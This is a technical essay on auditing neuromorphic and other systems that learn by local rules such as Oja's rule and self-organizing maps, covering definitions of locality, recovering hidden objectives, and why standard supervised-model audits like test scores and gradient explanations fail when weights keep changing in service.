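# Auditing systems that learn by local rules without a central supervisor

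## Local learning rules and what an audit is

A local learning rule is a formula by which each part of a system adjusts itself using only the signals that reach that part. A system built on such rules can keep adjusting for as long as it runs, with no overall score to improve and nothing directing the changes. This suits a sensor that has to cope with a changing environment on very little power, but it makes the system hard to vouch for. The state an auditor examined in March may no longer exist in June, even though every component works as designed.

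A parameter is a stored number that shapes what a system does with its input. In a neural network most parameters are weights, the strengths of the connections between units. An update rule is the formula that turns the current parameters and input into the next parameters. A global loss is a single score for the whole system that the designers train it to reduce, such as a classifier's average error over a million labelled photographs.

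### Backpropagation and the local alternative

Deep learning mostly relies on backpropagation, an update rule that starts from a global loss. The network runs an input forward through its layers, stores the activity of every unit, and computes the loss by comparing the output with the right answer. It then works backward, layer by layer, to find how much a small change in each unit's activity would have changed the loss. This is the unit's error, and each weight into the unit changes in proportion to the error times the activity of the sending unit.

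Every part of that product except the error is available at the connection itself. For a unit in an early layer, the error depends on weights and activities in every later layer. Ahmad, Rueckauer and van Gerven write in *ERCIM News* that this is a problem for neuromorphic chips, which store memory next to the circuits that compute and have no global controller. Memory spread across the chip would have to communicate globally, and the network would have to stop its normal work during the backward pass.

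A local learning rule drops the propagated error or replaces it with something nearby. *NeuroTrain* (Caviglia, Marostica and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods for spiking networks (networks whose units exchange brief pulses), lists the usual substitutes: traces of recent spikes, a neuron's voltage, an error computed locally, signals from neighbouring units, and modulating signals from elsewhere.

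### What counts as local

The last item on that list is where the trouble starts. Is a signal from elsewhere still local once it has arrived?

Bredenberg, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing locality for normative synaptic plasticity models*, give a definition that at least makes the question precise. For each parameter k, write down a set S_k of the variables on which its update may depend. Let f_k be the update of that parameter, and let Z_i be any activity or parameter in the network. The rule is local with respect to those sets if

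∂f_k / ∂Z_i ≠ 0 in some state of the network ⇒ Z_i belongs to S_k.

The list must include every variable that can directly affect the update. The classic list for a connection consists of the activity of the sending neuron and the activity of the receiving neuron.

Listing the allowed variables by hand is tedious, and every new architecture needs new lists. Bredenberg and colleagues add a test that derives the list from the network's structure. A variable qualifies if it still depends statistically on the parameter when everything else is held fixed. In an ordinary layered network, this admits the receiving neuron, the neurons in the layer before it, and the other connections into the same receiver. It excludes the other neurons in the receiver's layer and everything further up or down the network. Many practical algorithms also need one or two extra variables, such as a reward broadcast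 to all connections. Backpropagation passes only if every neuron gets its own error signal as an extra, and allowing that would admit most of what the word "local" was supposed to rule out.

The definition leaves open what information a local rule may use, and researchers disagree about this. Khacef, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity*, are strict and require the information to come from the two neurons that the connection joins and to be accessible immediately. This excludes a broadcast reward, even though it reaches the connection. Caviglia and colleagues are much more permissive and accept information available at the level of the connection, the neuron or the layer. Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, call locality "a slippery concept" because nobody knows exactly which chemical signals a biological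 synapse can use. Bredenberg and Savin think it may be reasonable to give a model's synapses information about reward, since chemicals such as dopamine can carry it and spread diffusely through the brain.

The permissive reading works better for an audit, provided that the claim of local learning comes with a list of the signals the rule may use. Bredenberg and colleagues concede that any rule qualifies if the list is generous enough, so the claim that a chip "learns locally" is meaningless without the list. With it, an auditor can read the update code and check whether the rule uses any other signals. A local learning rule is therefore a rule that changes each parameter using only signals available at that parameter or unit, and a broadcast signal counts as available if the list names it. Naming broadcast signals matters because whoever controls a broadcast reward can steer every connection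 at once.

### The main families of rule

Hebbian rules go back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. The change in the weight equals a small learning rate times the sender's activity times the receiver's. Hebb supplied no active mechanism for weakening a connection, and under this formula the weights grow without limit. A set of MIT lecture slides gives a short proof: the squared length of the weight vector grows in proportion to the square of the unit's output, which is never negative. Later rules limit this growth. One, published by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro in 1982, weakens the connection when the receiver's activity is low and strengthens it when that activity is high.

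Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, or STDP, adjusts a connection according to the order of the sender's and receiver's pulses, or spikes. In experiments from the 1990s that Khacef and colleagues review, a connection strengthened when the sender spiked 10 milliseconds before the receiver and weakened when the order was reversed. A gap of 100 milliseconds had no effect. At high firing rates, connections strengthen whatever the order, so timing only partly explains how real synapses change. This limitation hardly matters on a chip, where engineers choose the STDP formula.

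In a three-factor rule, joint activity of the sender and receiver leaves a temporary mark on their connection, called an eligibility trace. The connection's weight changes only if a further signal arrives, such as a reward or a sign of novelty. The rule can therefore credit events milliseconds apart for an outcome that follows seconds later. REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, uses a related form of update, in which the reward is multiplied by a quantity that each connection can compute from local information.

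Under competitive rules, units compete to respond to each input. In a winner-take-all circuit, the most strongly driven unit suppresses the rest. In the simplest version, only the winner learns, by moving its weights a fraction of the way towards the current input. Different units end up specializing in different clusters of inputs, even though nobody labelled the clusters. The starting weights and the order of the inputs can affect which unit specializes in which cluster. Self-organizing networks, which engineers have tested in aircraft flight control, draw on the same idea.

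### One unit and two sensors

The smallest useful specimen is a single unit with two inputs, learning by a rule that the Finnish researcher Erkki Oja published in 1982. The unit's output is y = w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs, and after each input the weights change by

change in w = rate × y × (x − y w).

The first part, rate × y × x, is the plain Hebbian rule. The subtracted part is a forgetting term, which grows with the output and keeps the weights from growing without limit. To update a weight, the rule uses only that weight, its input and the unit's own output. All of these are present at the unit, so the rule is local even by a strict definition.

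With w = (0.6, 0.8), x = (1, 1) and a rate of 0.1, the output y is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. This gives y w = (0.84, 1.12) and x − y w = (0.16, −0.12). Multiplying by 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14 gives a change of (0.0224, −0.0168), so the new w is (0.6224, 0.7832). The two weights have moved closer together, and the length of w is still almost exactly 1. Plain Hebb would have given (0.74, 0.94), with a length of about 1.2 after one step.

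Locality is easily lost. Sanger's rule extends Oja's to several units so that each picks out a different pattern. *Speeding up PCA with priming* (2021) gives its formula. As written, the rule fails the strict test because the second unit's update contains the first unit's output and weights.

When the learning rate is small, w follows its average change over many inputs, which is proportional to C w − (wᵀC w) w. C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, which are assumed to average zero. Its diagonal entries give how much each sensor varies, and its other entries give how far the two sensors vary together. The average change is zero when w is an eigenvector of C with length 1, meaning that C stretches w without turning it. *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer* (Oja, 1982) showed that w tends towards the eigenvector that C stretches most, which is the direction in which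 the inputs vary most, provided that the statistics of the input stay the same.

To make this concrete, picture two strain gauges on opposite faces of a metal beam. While the beam is mainly pulled and pushed along its length, both gauges read high together and low together, and the covariance is

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

This matrix stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 3 and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The unit therefore settles near w = (0.71, 0.71) or (−0.71, −0.71) and outputs the sum of the two sensor readings, which is the load along the beam.

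Now the use of the beam changes, and it mostly bends. One face stretches while the other shortens, and the covariance becomes

C = [[2, −1], [−1, 2]].

The two factors have swapped. The old weights are still an equilibrium on average, but an unstable one. Any slight tilt towards (1, −1) grows by about 2% per input at a learning rate of 0.01, and ordinary variation in the inputs is enough to cause a tilt. Starting from a tilt of one part in a hundred, the unit takes roughly 230 inputs to get halfway to (1, −1), where its output depends on only one gauge. After roughly another 230 inputs, its output is the difference between the two gauges, which measures bending.

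Nothing is broken in this story. The gauges are accurate, the arithmetic is right, and the chip has executed its rule faithfully at every step. Even the variance of the output is 3 before the change and 3 again once the unit has settled, with a dip to 1 in between. Yet any equipment downstream that takes y for the load along the beam now receives something else. (Whether the unit was serving one hidden objective the whole time is a separate question.)

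Whether a unit can keep adapting depends on its learning rate. *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders* (2022) notes that the proof of convergence lets the rate vary over time under mild conditions, and the usual choice is a rate that falls towards zero. The unit's weights then eventually settle. An engineer who wants the unit to keep adapting has to keep the rate well above zero and accept that the weights will never stop fluctuating.

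### Three properties that come apart

Descriptions of systems like this one often treat three properties as one: no global loss, no central supervisor, and change in service. A central supervisor is anything that gives the system correct answers or coordinates updates to its parts. Change in service means that the parameters keep changing after the system is put into use. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

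A Hopfield network, a memory that completes a stored pattern from a fragment, can lack a global loss but still have a supervisor and weights that stay fixed in service. The operator acts as the supervisor by choosing the patterns, and a Hebbian formula writes them into the weights. Bredenberg and Savin point out that this learning is valuable because it creates stable states towards which the network's activity settles, and that direct minimization of an objective does not account for this value.

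A system can lack a supervisor but still have a global loss and stay fixed in service. Suppose a designer derives a learning rule from one objective for the whole network, and the rule uses only the activity at each connection. The designer runs the rule on unlabelled recordings in the factory and fixes the weights before sale. No one supplies answers and no mechanism coordinates the updates. A system can also have a global loss and a supervisor but change in service, which is the most familiar case. For example, a bank might retrain its fraud filter every night on cases labelled by its investigators.

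A local learning rule can still have a teacher and a loss. Ahmad and colleagues developed GAIT-Prop, in which every unit computes its own weight changes from its own activity, but that activity carries a signal derived from the network's desired output. Under some limited constraints, the updates are identical to those of backpropagation, and the method matched backpropagation's performance on three small image benchmarks. An auditor therefore cannot tell from local updates alone whether there is a score to test the system against.

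When left running, the two-sensor unit changes in service without a supervisor, and nobody gave it a loss function. A market of pricing algorithms is a mixed case because each program is meant to raise its seller's profit, but there is no score for the market as a whole.

### What an audit is, and what the auditor may see

*A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) describes auditing as a structured, independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence to assess how well a system adheres to standards, regulations or norms. In short, an audit is an independent check, based on evidence, of a claim against a criterion, which is a written, measurable condition. For the beam, the claim might be that the unit reports the load along its length. The criterion might be that w lies within ten degrees of (0.71, 0.71), and the evidence might be the weights themselves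 or a record of outputs.

How good the evidence can be depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the levels that most later writing uses:

- With black-box access, the auditor can choose inputs, submit them and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as the activity of some units. In its most generous form, "de facto white-box" access, the auditor can run any procedure on the system indirectly but cannot copy its parameters.
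- With white-box access, the auditor sees everything in the system, including weights and activations, and can retrain it.
- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the system came to be and how people use it: source code, training data, settings, documentation, the developer's own test results.

Researchers disagree about the value of black-box access, the lowest level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) holds that it is the minimum an audit needs. The paper's case for black-box access is that it works for any kind of system, is easy to repeat, and gives results guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues do not deny that it is useful, but argue that outputs alone give a poor chance of finding rare failures and that the auditor's choice of questions biases the result.

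The case for black-box testing is weaker when a system keeps learning in service, because each query is also an input that can change the system. Neither side mainly had this problem in mind. Two queries are enough to find out what the two-sensor unit reports. Once it has settled on the sum, (1, 1) gives an output of about 1.4 and (1, −1) gives 0. These two queries leave the settled weights unchanged, because the forgetting term exactly cancels the Hebbian term for (1, 1) and the output is zero for (1, −1). Almost any other query changes them. At a learning rate of 0.1, for example, the input (1, 0) shifts w from (0.71, 0.71) to about (0.74, 0.67). If somebody switches learning off to prevent this, the auditor is testing a unit that lacks the property at issue, which is that the unit in service keeps learning.

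White-box access avoids the problem with queries, because reading the two weights doesn't change them. But it gives the auditor only a copy of the parameters at one moment. To predict how the weights will change, the auditor also needs the update rule, the learning rate and the statistics of the input. With these, the auditor can predict the move from sum to difference before it happens. Casper and colleagues classify this kind of information as outside-the-box, which is sensible for a system whose training ended before the audit began. In a system that is still learning, though, the update rule is as much a working part as the weights are. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by contrast, includes the training procedure and the source code in white-box access. An auditor negotiating terms would do better to request the rule, the rate and the input records by name than to request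 "white-box access".

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* that neuromorphic systems resist black-box, white-box and outside-the-box audits because their weights keep changing in response to their surroundings. They base this on the hardware's design and do not report an attempted audit, so their claim is best read as a warning about audit methods built for static models.

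### Where such learners run in 2026

Systems that learn by local rules are found mostly in laboratories. The best-known neuromorphic platforms include Intel's Loihi and the large research machines SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. Kashif and colleagues describe the field as still moving from prototypes to real-world use. They mention small health monitors that would detect heart or nerve anomalies in real time, but these are still being explored. Khacef and colleagues cite research on local rules for adaptive control, for linking sensing to movement and for extracting features from signals. Neuromorphic chips do not necessarily learn while in use. IBM's NorthPole chip, for example, has run inference on a language model with three billion parameters, producing outputs from weights that training had already set.

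Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that developers still freeze a frontier language model's weights when they deploy it. Assistants that seem to remember a user retrieve notes from a separate store, so their answers can change while their weights stay the same. An October 2026 opinion column in Mint also describes the practice of freezing weights, predicts that it will end, and gives safety concerns as the probable reason no laboratory has yet released a model that updates itself.

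The exceptions so far come from research. In work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in June 2025 and cited in the column, language models wrote their own training notes and used them to update their weights. A model with one billion parameters went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, places a small memory module beside a frozen core, and the module changes its own weights during use whenever an input is surprising. In both cases the weights change in service, but neither account suggests that the models learn by local rules or without a loss. An auditor of such a model would therefore have to deal with changing weights but might still have a score to test them against.

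## When a local rule has a hidden objective and when it has none

The two-sensor unit's rule may be improving a score even though nobody gave it one. If so, the auditor can compute that score for the approved weights and for today's weights, and a fall suggests that the learning has gone wrong. If no such score exists, a number chosen in its place can rise and fall without meaning anything. For a small rule, a few lines of calculus largely settle which case applies.

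### The symmetry test

Let F(w) be the average change that the rule makes when the weights are at w. Suppose that F is the gradient of some function E, so that the rule always moves the weights in the direction in which E rises fastest. Each component F_i is then the slope of E along weight i, and the partial derivative of F_i with respect to weight j is a second derivative of E. The order of differentiation makes no difference to a second derivative, so for every pair of weights

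∂F_i / ∂w_j = ∂F_j / ∂w_i.

If F is a gradient, its table of partial derivatives is symmetric, meaning that nudging weight j changes the update of weight i exactly as much as nudging weight i changes the update of weight j. A single unequal pair therefore rules out a gradient. Symmetry also guarantees that F is a gradient if F is smooth and the weights can take any real values.

Plain Hebbian learning has a hidden objective. Its average change to the weights w is Cw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The partial derivatives of Cw are the entries of C, which is symmetric, so the average change is the gradient of an objective. That objective is ½wᵀCw, half the variance of the output. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* (Brito and Gerstner, 2016) treats a much wider family of rules, in which the change is the input x times some function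 f of the weighted sum wᵀx. Every rule of this form performs gradient ascent on the average of G(wᵀx), where G is the function whose derivative is f.

An objective recovered this way can predict what a unit will learn. Brito and Gerstner took five versions of f from common models of sensory learning and computed the objective for several candidate weight patterns, using patches of natural images as input. A detector for a small, oriented edge scored highest under all five. Units they then trained with these rules became detectors of that kind. Reversing the sign of f gave random-looking patterns.

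However, the objective of plain Hebbian learning has no maximum, because longer weight vectors always give more variance. A usable rule must limit the growth of the weights, and adding that limit tends to break the symmetry.

### Oja's rule fails the test and still climbs

Oja's rule holds the weights back with its forgetting term, and its average change is Cw − (wᵀCw)w. Take two sensors that vary independently, the first with variance 2 and the second with variance 1, so that C = diag(2, 1). The two components of the average change are

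F₁ = 2w₁ − (2w₁² + w₂²)w₁
F₂ = w₂ − (2w₁² + w₂²)w₂.

The derivative of F₁ with respect to w₂ is −2w₁w₂, and the derivative of F₂ with respect to w₁ is −4w₁w₂. At w = (0.6, 0.8) these are −0.96 and −1.92. They differ, so the averaged rule is not the gradient of any function of the two weights.

An auditor who stopped here would give up too early. At the same point the average change is (0.384, −0.288), which is at right angles to w, so the length of w stays at 1 and the weights slide around the unit circle. On that circle the output variance wᵀCw rises at the rate

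2(|Cw|² − (wᵀCw)²).

This is never negative when w has length 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it is zero only when w is an eigenvector of C. At (0.6, 0.8) the variance is 1.36 and rises at a rate of about 0.46 per unit of learning time. It keeps rising until it reaches 2, where the unit responds only to the first sensor. When w has any other length, the quantity to track is wᵀCw divided by the squared length of w, and a similar calculation shows that it never falls from any nonzero starting point. The symmetry test checks whether the rule follows the steepest route up some function, but an auditor only needs a function that keeps rising as the rule runs.

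Brito and Gerstner also obtain Oja's rule by gradient descent on a reconstruction error, ½|x − wy|², where wy is an attempt to rebuild the input from the output alone. This is consistent with the failed test because the derivation holds y fixed while differentiating. But y is itself wᵀx, and letting it vary adds a term proportional to 1 − |w|². That term vanishes when w has length 1, so the rule matches the full gradient there but not at other lengths.

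The unit on the beam did have a hidden objective, but whether its score rose or fell depends on which inputs are used to calculate it. When the beam stopped stretching and started bending, the unit switched from reporting the sum of the gauges to reporting their difference. This raised its score from 1 to 3 on the new inputs, so the learning worked, but lowered it from 3 to 1 under the old covariance matrix. An auditor who wants to know whether the learning still works should use current inputs. To check whether the unit still reports what it did at approval, the auditor should freeze the covariance matrix along with the reference version, the snapshot that was approved.

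### Two learners in a circle

For some rules no function will do. Suppose that w₁ changes in proportion to w₂, and w₂ changes in proportion to −w₁. The off-diagonal derivatives are 1 and −1, so the rule fails the symmetry test, as Oja's did. This time there is no substitute. If the steps are very small, the weights travel round a circle and return to where they began. Any function that fell steadily on the way would have to be lower on arrival than at departure, at the same point, which is impossible. (Steps of finite size turn the circle into a slow outward spiral. The length of w then does rise steadily, but only as a by-product of the step size.)

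This rotation can arise when two learners have opposing payoffs. Suppose one learner controls w₁ and receives a payoff of w₁w₂, while a second controls w₂ and receives −w₁w₂. If each follows the gradient of its own payoff, the result is exactly the rotation above. Each learner correctly pursues its own objective at every instant, but the pair as a whole has no objective. Bredenberg and Savin raise the same possibility for the brain, which may be a collection of interacting systems whose goals only partly overlap, so that improving one can harm another. A market of pricing algorithms could have the same problem.

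Adding a little decay gives the system a measure of progress. If each weight also loses a tenth of its value per unit of time, the circle becomes an inward spiral, and the squared length of w falls steadily. But this quantity only measures how close the weights are to zero, and its reliable improvement isn't necessarily something anybody wants.

### The self-organizing map

The self-organizing map, which Teuvo Kohonen proposed in 1982, is a competitive rule with a neighbourhood. The units sit on a line or a grid, and the unit whose weight vector is nearest to the input wins. The winner's neighbours on the grid learn too, by smaller amounts:

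change in w_s = rate × h(r, s) × (v − w_s).

Here v is the input, r is the winning unit, and h(r, s) is usually 1 for the winner and smaller for units further away. Neighbouring units come to respond to similar inputs. This looks like a process that minimizes an objective.

Erwin, Obermayer and Schulten (1992) proved in *Self-organizing maps* that the self-organizing map does not descend any single energy function, meaning a quantity that the learning process reduces. They calculated the average change in each weight for the simplest case, a chain of units learning from numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A rule can fail the plain symmetry test merely because its steps are a gradient multiplied by some factor that depends on the weights, but the map also failed a version of the test that allows for any such factor.

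A chain of three units with weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 shows where the asymmetry comes from. Here h is 1 for the winner, 0.5 for a unit next to it and 0 for a unit two places away. A small change in unit 2's weight changes unit 1's average update by 0.15 times that amount. The same change in unit 1's weight changes unit 2's average update by only 0.0375 times that amount. The difference comes from the border between the inputs that unit 2 wins and those that unit 3 wins, which moves with unit 2's weight but not with unit 1's. Moving it affects unit 1 because unit 1 learns at half strength from inputs that unit 2 wins and not at all from inputs that unit 3 wins.

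Each unit in the map has its own energy function, although these functions conflict when added together. Erwin and colleagues proved that the weights of a one-dimensional chain end up in ascending or descending order with probability one, and stay in order, if the neighbourhood function falls with distance and the learning rate is constant and small. An auditor can therefore check a chain for order. Progress towards order is harder to check, because the obvious measure, the number of places where the sequence of weights changes direction, can rise for a while under many common neighbourhood functions. Erwin and colleagues doubted that any strict proof of convergence was possible for maps with more dimensions.

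Whether the map has an energy also depends on the inputs. *Theoretical Aspects of the SOM Algorithm* (2007) gives an explicit one for a finite set of inputs and a fixed neighbourhood. It is the sum of the squared distances from an input to all the units, weighted by h centred on the winner and averaged over the inputs. The rule descends this function as long as no input changes its winner, but the function can jump when an input crosses a border. The borders mostly run between the inputs when there are finitely many, but a continuous distribution always has some inputs exactly on a border, so the jumps never go away. An auditor who replays a finite log can therefore calculate an energy that the map in service, fed by a continuous stream, does not strictly descend. This energy is a good approximation once the map is well ordered, and Erwin and colleagues found that the finished map very nearly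 minimizes it. It is a poor guide while the map is disordered, which is when an auditor would most want one.

A small change of design removes the problem. Heskes and Kappen (1993), in *Error potentials for self-organization*, traced the asymmetry to a mismatch, in that the standard map picks the winner by one quantity and then learns so as to reduce another. Their version uses a single quantity for both. The winner is the unit i with the smallest value of

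½ Σ_j h_ij |v − w_j|²,

which counts the distances to its neighbours as well as its own. At a border the two candidate winners now have equal values, so moving the border adds nothing. The update formula is otherwise Kohonen's, and it follows, on average, the gradient of the mean of that smallest value. Choosing the winner takes more multiplications, roughly one for each pair of connected neighbours. According to *A Rigorous Link Between Self-Organizing Maps and Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020), energy-based maps of this kind reproduce all the features of the original.

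Heskes and Kappen also used the energy to study a chain of three units, varying the strength of the pull between neighbours. Below a strength of about 0.082, the energy has six minima, of which two are the ordered arrangements and four are disordered and slightly worse. A chain caught in one of those four looks settled but is in the wrong arrangement. Above that strength, the disordered minima vanish. With the standard map, an auditor who sees the weights stop moving cannot tell whether they stopped in a good arrangement. With the modified map, the auditor can tell from the energy, and the manufacturer can choose a strength at which the disordered minima do not exist. For a designer who expects an audit, these benefits seem worth the extra multiplications.

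### The natural-gradient theorem

A recent theorem seems to make this search unnecessary. In *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) prove that essentially any rule that improves some scalar measure is gradient descent on that measure, provided one can choose how to define distance between sets of weights. Gradient descent with such a custom distance is called natural gradient descent. It changes the weights by −M⁻¹∇L instead of the usual −∇L, where L is the loss and M, the metric, is a symmetric matrix that assigns a positive length to every direction.

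The proof is short. Let g be the update and let y = −∇L be the direction in which the loss falls fastest. For small steps, the loss falls exactly when yᵀg is positive, meaning that the update and the steepest descent are less than 90 degrees apart. The task is to find a metric with Mg = y, because then g = M⁻¹y, which is the natural-gradient form. Shoji and colleagues take

M = yyᵀ / (yᵀg) + Σ u_i u_iᵀ,

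where the vectors u_i span all the directions at right angles to g. Applied to g, the sum gives zero and the first term gives y, as required. For any other vector x, the length xᵀMx is a sum of squares with positive coefficients. It could be zero only if x were at right angles to every u_i, and hence parallel to g, and also at right angles to y. That would make yᵀg zero, which the assumption rules out.

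Shoji and colleagues show further that every valid metric has this form, and they find the least distorted one. Its condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, is

κ = (1 + |sin ψ|) / (1 − |sin ψ|),

where ψ is the angle between the update and the steepest descent. When the two are parallel κ is 1, and the rule is ordinary gradient descent up to a change of step size. At 60 degrees κ is about 14. As the angle approaches 90 degrees, κ grows without limit. For updates in finite steps the theorem needs a sufficiently small learning rate, and the general claim, that any sequence of updates which improves a loss overall has this form, remains their conjecture.

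The theorem is consistent with Oja's rule failing the symmetry test, because the test assumes ordinary distance, while the theorem lets the metric vary from point to point. But the theorem is less useful to an auditor than its title suggests. The proof requires someone to name L, the loss the auditor is trying to identify, and show that the rule reduces it before there is any y to put into M.

Too many candidate objectives also fit the same system. Bredenberg and Savin point out that infinitely many objectives share any given minimum, so an auditor cannot work out which one a system was pursuing from the weights at which it settles. Their extreme case is the objective "behave exactly as observed", which every system meets and which explains nothing. Shoji and colleagues extend the theorem to losses that depend on time, which makes the problem acute. If the loss is minus the reading of a clock,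 it falls steadily whatever the weights do, so even the pure rotation counts as natural gradient descent once time is among the variables. If a supplier's proof of improvement rests on a time-varying loss, the auditor should ask how much of the improvement comes from the weights.

The angle between a rule's update and the gradient of a candidate score is still useful. For Oja's rule at (0.6, 0.8), the update and the gradient of the output variance are about 71 degrees apart, which gives M a condition number of 34. Much of that gradient points towards longer weights, and the forgetting term cancels that part. If the score is instead the variance divided by the squared length of the weights, the two directions coincide and the condition number is 1. Both scores rise under the rule at that point, but the second describes what the rule does much better. An auditor with several candidate scores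 can therefore rank them by the angles their gradients make with recorded updates. A small angle shows that the rule optimizes the score, but the auditor has to use the written criterion, not M, to judge whether the score should be optimized.

### Updates that only look Hebbian

*Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning* (Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin, 2026) gives a strong reason to doubt that an auditor could infer a system's learning rule and its objective from a record of weight changes. The paper studies networks trained in the ordinary way, with a global loss and weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Near the end of training, the part of the update that comes from the loss starts to resemble Hebbian learning, although the code contains no Hebbian rule.

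The explanation is that the learning signal and weight decay balance. When training has nearly settled, a layer's weights W hardly change on average, so the average learning signal (the update without the decay) must cancel the decay and equal γW, where γ is the decay strength. The average Hebbian update is the average of the layer's output times its input. Multiplying these two matrices entry by entry and summing gives γ times the mean squared output, which is positive. The average learning signal therefore points partly in the Hebbian direction. This result does not depend on the loss, so it applies to any learning signal that balances weight decay, including a useless one.

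Koplow and colleagues measured the alignment as a cosine, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In a small regression network trained by standard gradient descent, it rose from −0.10 without decay to 0.59 with the strongest decay they tried. In a small transformer, it rose from 0.00 to 0.88. They also used the output of a random, untrained network as the learning signal, from which the system could learn nothing. The alignment still reached 0.50 in the regression network, but only 0.09 in the transformer. In these tests, they had set the sign of the random updates based on a target size for the weights. Noise lowers the alignment, and enough of it makes the updates look anti-Hebbian, as if the rule weakened connections between units that are active together. In the regression experiments, the boundary between Hebbian-looking and anti-Hebbian-looking updates lay roughly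 where the decay strength is proportional to the variance of the noise.

The effect was found in small models. In larger ones, the alignment often became negative in some or all layers even with strong decay, which Koplow and colleagues cannot yet fully explain. They claim that the signature alone does not prove Hebbian learning, not that such learning is absent from brains. If a supplier offers logs of weight changes as evidence that a chip learns by a local Hebbian rule without a global loss, the logs are not enough, because a system trained on a global loss could have produced similar ones. The auditor needs the update code, or at least an intervention, such as removing the decay on a copy of the system. The learning signal of a truly Hebbian rule would still be Hebbian, whereas the gradient-trained networks lost the resemblance without decay.

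### Known, recoverable or absent

When the designer derived the rule from an objective, as Heskes and Kappen did with their map, the supplier can hand over the formula for that objective. The auditor then mostly has to verify it, by computing the objective's gradient on recorded inputs and checking that the average update moves in the direction that improves the objective. A supplier who has the formula but will not disclose it is withholding the easiest evidence to provide.

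Oja's rule belongs to a second group, in which nobody wrote an objective down but analysis can recover one. Recovering one requires the update rule and the input statistics, and it often works only within limits, such as weights of length 1 or a map already in order. A standard method applies near a resting point, where the average dynamics are approximately linear. If they are stable, solving one matrix equation gives a quadratic function that falls steadily. Shoji and colleagues use this construction for a linear system whose matrix is not symmetric. Such a function, called a Lyapunov function, can also serve as an alarm while the system runs, but it shows only that the weights are returning to the resting point, which may be a bad one.

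The rotating pair, like any collection of learners whose goals conflict in that way, has no hidden objective to recover, so the criterion has to come from outside the learning rule. An auditor should be slow to conclude that a system belongs in this category. The convincing evidence is that the weights leave a state and later return to it under unchanged inputs, with the noise averaged out. A failed symmetry test is not enough, since Oja's rule also fails it despite having an objective, and neither is the absence of a published energy function.

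## Which supervised-learning audits fail, and why

Engineers built the standard audit tools for supervised models, which learn from labelled examples and then stop. Most of the tools' failures on systems that learn by local rules occur because these systems never stop learning. Some tools also need a global loss or correct answers, which may not exist under a local learning rule.

### Test scores and loss curves

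A held-out test score is the share of correct answers a system gives on examples that its developers kept out of training. It predicts how the system will behave in service if somebody knows the correct answers, the test inputs resemble those the system will receive, and the system has not changed since the test.

A system with no central supervisor learned without correct answers, but an auditor can still supply some to test it. For the two-sensor unit on the beam, the auditor can apply known loads and compare each one with the output. This takes work, and it gets harder once the system is in use. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that correct answers may then arrive late or never.

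Changes after the test make the score even less reliable. Suppose the unit gets a perfect score on its load test on the day it settles on the sum of the two gauges. About 460 inputs after the beam starts to bend, its output has no correlation with the load, but its certificate is still on file. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that any test before release gives a narrow view, because inputs shift, users adapt, and companies can engineer a product to pass a known test, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Much of their argument concerns changes in the world around the model. A model that learns in service also changes itself, so its score can go out of date for both reasons.

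The test still works if the auditor runs it on a copy with learning switched off, dates the result and repeats the test often enough for the speed at which the rule changes the unit. At a learning rate of 0.01, the unit could move all the way from sum to difference between tests run a thousand inputs apart.

A training-loss curve plots the global loss against the number of training steps. Auditors use it to judge whether training has settled and whether anything disrupted it. A system without a global loss has no such curve. Neither of the other two properties causes this problem, since a bank that retrains its fraud filter every night still gets a curve from each run.

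If analysis has recovered a hidden objective, the auditor can plot it, but the curve may reveal little. In the beam unit, for example, the output variance dips and returns, which looks like a full recovery from a brief fault. Some local rules also give each layer of a network its own error to reduce. These curves are useful, but adding them up is a mistake because every layer that learns changes the inputs of the next one.

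### Explanations by gradient

A gradient-based explanation measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an image classifier, the result is a heat map over the picture. The method needs only the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which a locally trained unit also has, so it doesn't require a network trained by gradients.

For the two-sensor unit, that gradient is w. While the beam is mostly stretching, it is (0.71, 0.71), so both gauges count equally and in the same direction. Once the unit has adapted to bending, it is (0.71, −0.71), so the gauges still count equally but in opposite directions. Each explanation is correct on its own date and wrong on the other. The method is therefore limited because the unit changes in service, not because it lacks a loss function.

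Spiking networks are harder to audit because a small change in a neuron's input usually has no effect, but occasionally pushes its voltage over a threshold and adds a whole pulse. Kashif and colleagues argue that a heat map would require matching pulse trains across millions of neurons at microsecond resolution, and that people could not read the result. This objection is fair, but it would apply equally to a spiking network whose weights the manufacturer fixed at the factory, so it concerns pulses rather than learning. Engineers who train spiking networks by gradient descent replace the threshold with a smooth curve. An auditor can do the same, or slightly change the inputs to a copy of the network and observe the effect.

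None of this explains how the weights reached their current values. When a system keeps learning, that is usually what an auditor wants to know after an incident.

### The influence function, with a loss and without

An influence function estimates how a trained system would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or less. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) presents it as an alternative to heat maps because it traces a prediction to training examples rather than to parts of the input. The idea comes from statistics, and the usual machine-learning reference is Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

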